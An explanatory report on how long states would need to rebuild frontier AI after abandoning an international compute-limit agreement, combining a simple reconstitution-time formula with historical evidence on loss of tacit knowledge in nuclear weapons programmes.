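# How algorithmic progress, stored weights and know-how affect the time needed to rebuild frontier AI

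## What AI limits would restrict and what rebuilding means

Some researchers propose that states agree to stop artificial intelligence (AI) from advancing, or to hold it well below what they could already build. They worry that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, and that a country which holds back alone will fall behind its rivals. No such agreement is in force at the end of 2026. If a state abandoned one, the others would have to respond before it could build the banned AI, so much depends on how long that would take. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two leading AI powers and concludes that it holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

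### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They are set through training, a long automatic process of trial and correction, rather than chosen by programmers.

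The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes model development in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through the network. A language model, for example, predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model goes through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, so that it follows instructions or works through a problem in steps. This stage needs less computing and a good deal of human labour. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can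 run the model without training it again.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it, each a single addition or multiplication. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of known size, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

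Training needs many chips because a single chip would take far too long. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, is rated at just under 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 32,000 years to train Grok 4, while a hundred thousand would need about four months.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. The chips have to hold the weights in memory and pass requests through the network, but they don't have to adjust the weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Epoch AI likewise gives figures of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running copy. Kimi K3, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. They fill about 1.56 terabytes, and in July 2026 the chip maker AMD showed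 a single copy of the model running on eight of its GPUs. A company with millions of users needs data centres full of GPUs to run many copies at once, but a government that wanted the capability for a few purposes could manage with far fewer.

### A cap on training

Most proposals put their main limit on training because it needs so much hardware in one place. One of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains the full text of a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's researchers expect that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues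 want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

The core of their draft is a training cap, which bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP of compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that predate the agreement may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The authors added this separate limit because many such models are already in public hands. They see no way to stop people from using those models, but they think inspectors could still prevent large modifications.

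The draft measures compute, although the danger lies in what a model can do. MIRI explains in a post on the choice of numbers that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Inspectors can check compute before training begins.

A second rule requires any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is also too slow to be much use for a banned run. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters only a little above that size.

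Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap, even one below current practice, would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers can train under it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

### Deep limits and reconstitution time

A deep limit holds AI far below the level that states could reach with the chips and knowledge they have. The MIRI draft would impose a deep limit from its first day. Its ban would start at one five-hundredth of the training compute used for Grok 4 and a quarter of that used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. A training run at that threshold would cost around a million dollars, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Existing laws set higher thresholds.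 As a commenter on MIRI's post noted, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as starting at 10^26 FLOP.

MIRI's researchers deliberately proposed a low compute limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They also expected that such an agreement would take a year or two to come into effect, and that the same amount of compute would yield more capability by then.

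The limit of 10^24 operations is far below what existing hardware can perform. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. At half their rated speed, that many H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 22 minutes, although a real training run would not use them all so efficiently.

A limit that starts shallow can become deep as computing capacity grows. Gan uses Plan A, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, as a test case. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. At first, the pause holds AI at the frontier. But Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months even if no one is training new models. Capacity would grow about a thousandfold over five years, so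 by 2040 the pause would hold AI far below what the chips allowed.

Reconstitution time is the time from a decision to rebuild a banned capability to having it working. Scher and colleagues use a narrower term, breakout time, for the interval between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. They estimate that if states dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more just to rebuild the infrastructure. Under their draft agreement, states would keep their chips so that the world can go on using existing AI, although this shortens breakout time. The coalition could limit yearly chip production so that no party can stockpile chips for a quick withdrawal from the agreement.

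With the chips still intact, reconstitution time depends mostly on what else training requires: methods, data, stored weights and people who know how to run a large project.

### Leaving openly and building in secret

A state could openly abandon an agreement and put all its chips, engineers and money to work at once. The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during those months the state must give up its larger chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A government that meant to rebuild quickly would be very unlikely to follow this withdrawal procedure. The case that matters for reconstitution time is therefore a state that leaves and keeps its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their inspections,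 which are meant to detect cheating, would not prevent this, and they rely on enforcement instead.

Finke would make withdrawal easier and recommends only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier site so far took around four months, so this notice period is meant to let signatories stay ahead of an outside state that had started to build a large data centre. Finke distinguishes withdrawal from planned relaxation, in which the parties jointly raise the cap once a condition is met. The simplest condition is a fixed expiry date, but developers who are confident that the limit will lapse can use the remaining time to prepare, so part of the rebuilding would be done before the limit ended.

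A covert project is a secret programme to build banned AI while an agreement is in force. It may go unanswered while it stays hidden, but it must stay small to avoid detection. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. With unchanged methods, and at half the rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. An open programme with ten times as many chips would take four months. The same state, with the same knowledge, can therefore have two very different reconstitution times, and the gap between them narrows if training needs less compute.

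### Restoring and surpassing

The time also depends on whether the state wants to restore a capability that existed before the limits or surpass it by reaching one that never existed. The MIRI draft lets existing AI services keep running, so a state that left that agreement would have nothing to restore, and only surpassing would take time. The same is true of any cap that restricts new training and leaves existing models alone. The relevant time is then hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much compute or how many new ideas a superintelligent system would require.

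A limit could also withdraw existing models. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that leaving old models in use is acceptable only so long as none of them is catastrophically dangerous, which includes being able to do enough AI research to help produce a harmful successor. Once such a model existed, states would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously that dangerous. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so an agreement that took effect now might have to withdraw some of them.

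If a state withdrew from an agreement limiting AI, the time it needed to restore a frontier model could vary enormously, depending on whether it had kept a copy of the weights. A state with a copy would need only to load the file onto a modest number of chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to verify that every copy is gone. If the state had no copy, it would have to train the model again, which would take months of computing plus any preparation the run required. It would at least know that the model could be built and roughly how much compute had been enough the first time.

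Restoring frontier AI is harder for a state that was behind when the limits began. It never held the weights of its rival's best models and may know little about how the rival trained them. If it tried to match those models, much of the work would be new to its engineers, even though the models had existed before.

All of these times can change while an agreement lasts. The means of rebuilding may decay under limits, as unused skill in nuclear weapons design supposedly does, or they may improve, so that a state could rebuild faster the longer it had held back.

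## How to calculate the time needed to rebuild a capability

A short formula can represent decay and improvement together, which makes it possible to see when one outweighs the other. It is illustrative, because some of its terms are little more than guesses. Reconstitution time splits into the time a state needs to get ready for a training run and the time the run itself takes:

T(t) = P(t) + C(t)/K

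Here t is the number of years the limits have lasted when the state decides to rebuild, and T(t) is its reconstitution time. P(t) is the time spent on preparation, which includes finding people, assembling data, gathering chips in one place and debugging the software. C(t) is the training compute that the banned capability requires with the methods of year t. K is the number of useful operations the state's chips perform per second, so C(t)/K is the length of the training run in seconds.

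Forgetting raises P. If engineers leave the field while the limits last and nobody replaces them, preparation takes longer. Better methods and data lower C, and a yearly efficiency factor, g, describes how fast:

C(t) = C0/g^t

C0 is the compute required on the day the limits begin. If g is 3, a capability that takes 900 units of compute at the start takes 300 after one year and 100 after two. Epoch AI describes the same progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the actual compute of a run multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A method that halves the compute a model needs doubles effective compute, just as twice the chips would. Published estimates of g range from about 1.1 to 300, so it makes sense to try several values.

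### A worked example

Suppose C0 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure for Grok 4, and the state has 100,000 H100s. Each chip is rated at almost 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips run below their rated speed in a real run because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful work. At 40 percent utilisation, K is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

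That roughly matches the real run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips. Utilisation would then have been about 57 percent, though Epoch AI warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Other developers may have lower utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the pretraining runs of two Chinese companies, based on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At those rates, the example run would take between five and a half and thirteen months.

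Now suppose the limits last three years and the state keeps the same chips. At g = 1.3, the compute required falls by a factor of 2.2 and training takes 66 days. At g = 3, it falls by a factor of 27 and training takes 5.4 days. At g = 10, it falls by a factor of 1,000 and training takes three and a half hours.

A covert project would have fewer chips and more to gain:

| H100s | Training time at the start | After 3 years, g = 1.3 | After 3 years, g = 3 | After 3 years, g = 10 |
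|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 66 days | 5.4 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.8 years | 54 days | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 18 years | 18 months | 14 days |

A state that rebuilds openly with 100,000 chips saves less than five months. At about 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues become unsure that intelligence services would find a site. With that many chips, a training run that was infeasible at the start takes a year and a half at g = 3.

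Nobody would begin a 40-year run. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to think that even runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal. In the formula, a project with few chips can finish sooner by waiting for better methods before it starts training. At g = 3, waiting helps as long as the run would take more than about 11 months, because each month of delay then shortens the run by more than a month. A project with 1,000 chips would finish soonest if it started about three and a half years into the limits.

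### Why preparation becomes the floor

P is harder to estimate. If the state has to build a data centre, construction alone could take months. The four-month record for a frontier site is exceptional, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a site that draws a gigawatt of power. A state that already has data centres can skip this step, but it still has to reassign chips from other work, collect data and assemble a team. Many of these jobs can run in parallel, so P is closer to the duration of the slowest one than to the sum of them all.

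Suppose P stays at 120 days. When the limits begin, reconstitution time is 265 days, and training accounts for more than half of it. After three years at g = 3, it is 125 days, of which training is about 4 percent. At g = 10, it is 120 days. The training run is 37 times shorter at g = 10 than at g = 3, but the state gets its model only five days earlier, because T can't fall below P however fast training becomes.

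This also puts an upper limit on the amount of forgetting needed to cancel out progress. With 100,000 chips, training originally takes 145 days, so better methods can save at most 145 days. If losing skilled people adds more than 145 days to preparation, rebuilding takes longer than it would have on the first day, whatever the value of g.

Most of the saving in training time comes early. At g = 3, training time falls by 96 days in the first year of the limits, 32 in the second and 11 in the third. If forgetting added 30 days to preparation every year (an illustrative figure), reconstitution time would fall from 265 days to its minimum about a year and a half into the agreement, and then rise. It would be 196 days after two years and would pass 265 again during the fifth year.

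Algorithmic progress could save a covert project with 10,000 chips up to four years of training time, so lost know-how would have to add about four years of preparation to cancel that saving. The same loss of know-how could therefore slow down an open programme while a covert one still became faster.

The two terms also affect each other. A team that has never trained a large model will probably make mistakes, and when a run takes 145 days, each failure may delay the team by months. After three years at g = 3, the team could make 27 attempts in the time that one used to take. Falling compute requirements therefore shorten the delays caused by inexperience, which may offset some of the increase in P caused by forgetting.

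### Restoring a model from stored weights

If a state has kept the weights of a banned model and only wants that model back, C is zero, so reconstitution time is just P and doesn't depend on g. Preparation is also shorter, since the state needs no training data and no large cluster.

Copies of a model's weights are easy to keep. Barnett points out that developers normally train with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints.

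If the state wants to surpass the old model, C is above zero again. The state could continue training from the stored weights, and C would then cover only the additional training. How much time this saves depends on how far the new capability is from the old one and on whether the old network is a good base for it.

### When a banned capability fits under a cap

If C keeps falling, there comes a point when developers can reach the banned capability without breaking the training cap. Call the cap L and the time until that point t*. At t*, the compute required equals the cap:

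C0/g^(t*) = L

Rearranging gives g^(t*) = C0/L, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t* = log(C0/L)/log(g)

For Grok 4's compute and the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, C0/L is 500. That makes t* about 24 years at g = 1.3, 5.7 years at g = 3 and 2.7 years at g = 10. The compute needed for the same capability would fall below the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, under which runs don't need approval, after 41, 9.8 or 4.7 years for the same values of g.

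Developers could legally match a model much sooner if its training compute was closer to the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the compute the cap allows, so at g = 3 a developer could legally match it after 15 months.

Neither P nor K appears in this equation, so t* doesn't depend on how many chips a state has or how long it needs to prepare. It depends only on the cap and the methods available. It is disputed whether g would stay as high once an agreement had banned large training runs, and a lower g would make t* later.

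As C falls, inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues note that if compute requirements fall threefold a year, so does the size of the clusters that need monitoring. To hold capability constant, states would have to divide the cap by g every year.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is probably the work before the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on the final training of their released models with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final training accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, it accounted for 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models the companies never released.

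This money mostly buys time on chips, so the shares translate roughly into time. A state that had to repeat all of that work on the example's 100,000 chips would need between 1.8 and 4 years instead of 145 days. This is surely too high for restoring a known model, because research budgets also cover dead ends and other projects. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

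A state that wants to surpass the old frontier has no leader to learn from. A report on the speed of AI progress from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how much compute would be enough to train AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. It assumes that experts would first have two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design a training run. Those years belong in P in the formula, and they would add far more time than a few months of training.

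The formula fits post-training badly. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Using a single K for the whole process therefore underestimates the time needed. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure its trend. If post-training efficiency improves more slowly than pretraining efficiency, post-training will take up a growing share of the rebuild time.

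Progress is also less smooth than g^t implies. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would bring t* forward by nearly two years at g = 3, and by seven and a half years at g = 1.3. Some methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so g may depend on scale.

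K is unlikely to stay fixed unless an agreement also limits chips. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a state's chips grew at the faster of these rates for three years while methods stood still, the 145-day run would take about four days. That is a larger reduction than g = 3 produced in the example. Gan relies on this kind of growth to conclude that the time to respond shrinks during a pause. Limits on chip production might therefore matter as much as limits on research.

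The formula also covers only the time until the model is ready, and leaves out the chips needed for widespread use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving around a billion users. A state with 100,000 chips would need far more hardware to use its model across an economy.

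All of these calculations need a value for C0, which is available only for models that someone has already trained. Even then, C0 is a loose guide to capability. Epoch AI has noted that GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. If the true C0 is ten times higher than the value used, the training run takes ten times as long, and t* comes about two years later at g = 3 or almost nine years later at g = 1.3.

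For capabilities that nobody has built, the error could be much larger than tenfold. Open Philanthropy's report gives a best guess that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. It treats anything from ten times to a hundred million times as plausible. At g = 3, better methods alone would take about two years to make up the smallest difference and 17 years to make up the largest.

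## How knowledge of nuclear weapons design is lost

A state that forgets how to build a banned technology can need longer to prepare before rebuilding it, and much of the evidence for how this happens comes from nuclear weapons. In a 1995 article, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that some of the knowledge needed to make these weapons exists only in the people who do the work. They argued that if the work stopped for long enough, this knowledge would disappear, and a state that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them. This challenged the conventional view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks and the general design of an atomic bomb has been public for decades.

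### Tacit knowledge and the case for uninvention

Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody could. For example, parents teach their children to ride a bicycle by showing them and letting them practice, because no list of instructions would be enough.

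Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-20th-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi concluded that governments should not try to direct science, because they could never possess the knowledge it depends on. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented by Ernest Lawrence. Lawrence and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students.

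MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons has four steps:

1. Designing and producing the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, diagrams and computer programs.
2. People acquire this knowledge through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.
3. If design and production stop for long enough (they suggest two generations), everyone who has the knowledge will retire and die without passing it on.
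4. A state that later wanted the weapons would still have documents, and perhaps some old bombs, but these would not contain enough instructions to make a copy. It would have to rediscover the rest by trial and error, which need not be any easier the second time.

The third step follows almost automatically from the first two. It is much less clear how far weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, or whether a state could find the same skills elsewhere.

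### How hard the first programmes were

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the nuclear physics. Many of them thought the only real difficulty would be producing the fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work there would be too easy.

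The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering problems that had looked trivial. For instance, the physicists had expected to buy one major component from the military, but ended up designing and testing it themselves.

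This shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, the missing knowledge could have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. Later programmes are a better test of their argument because they could start from what the first programme had learned.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
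| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they helped write from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Shredded but legible notes that Soviet advisers left behind |

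The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The Soviet team had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, initially asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later recalled that, despite the stolen documents, his scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The documents did save some effort by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

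Britain had written records and more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. They could describe the bomb's components clearly but knew much less about how to make them. An early plan for Britain's atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team also changed the design twice and never produced an exact copy.

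These durations also depend on things other than weapons design. Each of the five countries had to produce its own fissile material, which usually took far more money and labour than design did, and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design takes. They also acknowledge that, as far as anyone knows, every overseas programme succeeded with its first test. This counts against a strong version of their thesis, because some of those tests should have failed if the missing skills were as hard to acquire as it implies.

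The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its staff could read the documents from Los Alamos, yet their first two bombs failed in 1953, and they had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to copy the old ones.

These countries were also developing nuclear weapons for the first time, not recovering lost knowledge. A state that had once built them would probably have better records and more relevant industry than most newcomers did.

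### What designers know

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all of them American. Designers there relied on large computer programs that simulated explosions but contained many approximations. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in the test came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers had a feel for when to trust a program and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They called this judgement and developed it over years of comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests.

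One designer had tried to write down everything about nuclear weapons design in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Interviewees estimated that a new recruit, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated seventy.

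Production depended on judgement too. Written specifications were never exact enough to guarantee that a factory could reproduce a weapon, so workers learned to fill the gaps. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and the factories asked designers which ones were serious. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

Many of the designers opposed a proposed ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. So did the laboratories' computing specialists, though one might have expected them to defend their computer programs.

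A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced warheads. The armed forces wanted weapons that were small and light for their power, which pushed designers close to the point where a slight error could make a warhead fail. Larger, simpler bombs tolerate larger errors. The second stage of a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off a much larger one, may also depend less on judgement. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs took less time than it did.

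### Fogbank

In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It needed a secret material code-named Fogbank, which the United States had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why the work had gone wrong and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The original facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

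The NNSA knew about these problems from the start. It planned to practise in the pilot plant first, then open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. It also considered an easier substitute, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did less work in the pilot plant than planned. In March 2007, it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million, a third of which was spent developing a substitute.

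The technical cause of the Fogbank problem seems to have been an impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's commentary on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, identifies it as the key. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a much weaker source, says that modern cleaning processes had removed a substance that produced an impurity the material needed, and that the original makers had not understood the impurity's importance. If that is right, they could not have recorded that importance.

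GAO mostly blamed poor management for the delay. The delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, concluded that the audit showed mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. An NNSA spokesman denied in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* that the department had lost crucial skills, but admitted that keeping and training weapons scientists was a continuing concern.

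Both explanations can be true. The NNSA had lost the knowledge, but it might well have recovered it on time with the full two years it had planned for. The agency later said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Fogbank was also a fairly easy test of recovery, because it was a single material and the laboratories and factories around it had never stopped working. A later GAO study, described in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*, found that the NNSA also lacked the knowledge to produce other specialised materials because earlier staff had documented the recipes poorly or seldom used them.

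### What a beginner can do

However, a country without nuclear weapons may be able to design one from public information. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, named for the next country to get the bomb. It recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and gave them access only to unclassified material. The official account, Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), is heavily redacted. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the physicists worked part-time for about three years and produced a design that experts judged workable. The main obstacle to building the weapon would have been getting fissile material.

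That result suggests that designing at least a simple weapon does not require a ten-year apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence about production, because the three physicists never had to build their bomb. At Los Alamos, and later in the Soviet Union and Britain, much of the hardest work was making parts that matched the design.

A group that wanted only a crude bomb might avoid some of that work too. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with fissile material could make a workable weapon using readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. In a later, more cautious analysis, Taylor and his colleagues still considered such a bomb possible but emphasised that its makers would need hands-on experience in several specialised fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nobody can rule out a route that takes little skill.

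They give two other reasons to expect reinvention to be easier than the original invention. The Manhattan Project had to find out whether a bomb was possible, whereas everyone since 1945 has known that it is. Related industries also preserve some of the necessary skills. People who work in nuclear power learn to handle fissile materials and predict how they behave, and makers of some conventional weapons know how to shape explosions precisely.

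Skill can also turn into equipment that anyone can buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician who could get it to work, but now laboratories can buy a machine and train people to use it. Weapons design has changed similarly. By the mid-1990s, computers as fast as those of the American weapons laboratories in the early 1970s were cheap and easy to find, and companies sold programs derived from the laboratories' own.

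Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon suggests that purchases cannot fully replace experience. From the mid-1970s, Iraq spent heavily on the programme, bought specialised equipment from Western companies and collected the published research. It still had no weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991, and inspectors later found that a shortage of skilled people had held back both the production of fissile material and the design of the bomb. Israel had also set the programme back in 1981 by bombing the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

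Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme. He expects it to cause more failures in the early stages, raise the cost and lengthen the programme, which gives other governments more time to respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare tacit knowledge to friction. They expect that rebuilding an arsenal after a long halt would take considerable effort even with detailed records, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to detect the attempt before it succeeded.

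### Preserving knowledge without nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its designers have gone more than three decades without the experience that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees valued most. But it has continued the rest of the work. Los Alamos still sets off mock weapons in which another metal replaces the plutonium, and takes X-ray images of the implosion. In September 2025, it resumed a type of experiment that captures plutonium in motion, last carried out there in 2007.

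Los Alamos National Laboratory also works to preserve what earlier staff knew. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an edition of the laboratory's national security magazine, describes how records from Rocky Flats, a closed factory in Colorado, now help staff make plutonium cores for warheads. Workers at the factory had made thousands of these cores and documented each process in detail. Los Alamos has also built a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million classified documents. Terrier's manager estimated that cataloguing and indexing eight decades of records by hand would have taken about 2,000 years.

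A chatbot can find only what someone wrote down. According to Terrier's technical lead, most of the people who created the information have left. The laboratory therefore also relies on mentoring to pass on lessons that manuals and databases don't contain.

Better simulation can make up for some lost experience by making it possible to work around a missing skill instead of recovering it. When the NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank, its computer models were not good enough to establish that the new material would behave identically. By 2007 the models had improved enough that Los Alamos planned to certify a substitute.

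All this makes the American case a poor test of uninvention. It shows that a rich state can keep a weapons programme going without full tests if it spends heavily. No one knows how much knowledge would remain after the laboratories closed, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, is the closest case.

### Disarmament as the unmaking of a system

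Tacit knowledge is only one of the things a state would have to lose. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a nuclear weapons programme as a large system of people, factories, organisations and political support. Governments have to keep funding the system, managers have to keep recruiting and training staff, and someone has to replace ageing equipment. Without that constant maintenance, the system gradually deteriorates and becomes harder to rebuild.

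Ritchie draws on research into how other technologies disappear, and describes nuclear weapons as a system of links between materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, such as the belief that these weapons make a country safe. Disarmament is harder to reverse if it breaks all of these links. A state that dismantled its bombs but kept the components, factories and staff could rebuild quickly. Rebuilding would take longer if the state also closed the factories and dispersed the staff, and longer still if it gave up civil nuclear power.

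Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee that a state will never rearm. A disarmed state would probably manage to rearm if it were determined enough and did not care about the time, difficulty or cost. He therefore argues that disarmament should weaken both a state's capacity to rebuild and its intention to do so. This claim is more modest than the word "uninvention" implies, and it fits the evidence better. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar point when they write that uninvention would also require controlling fissile material and changing what states believe to be in their interest.

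### How fast different kinds of knowledge decay

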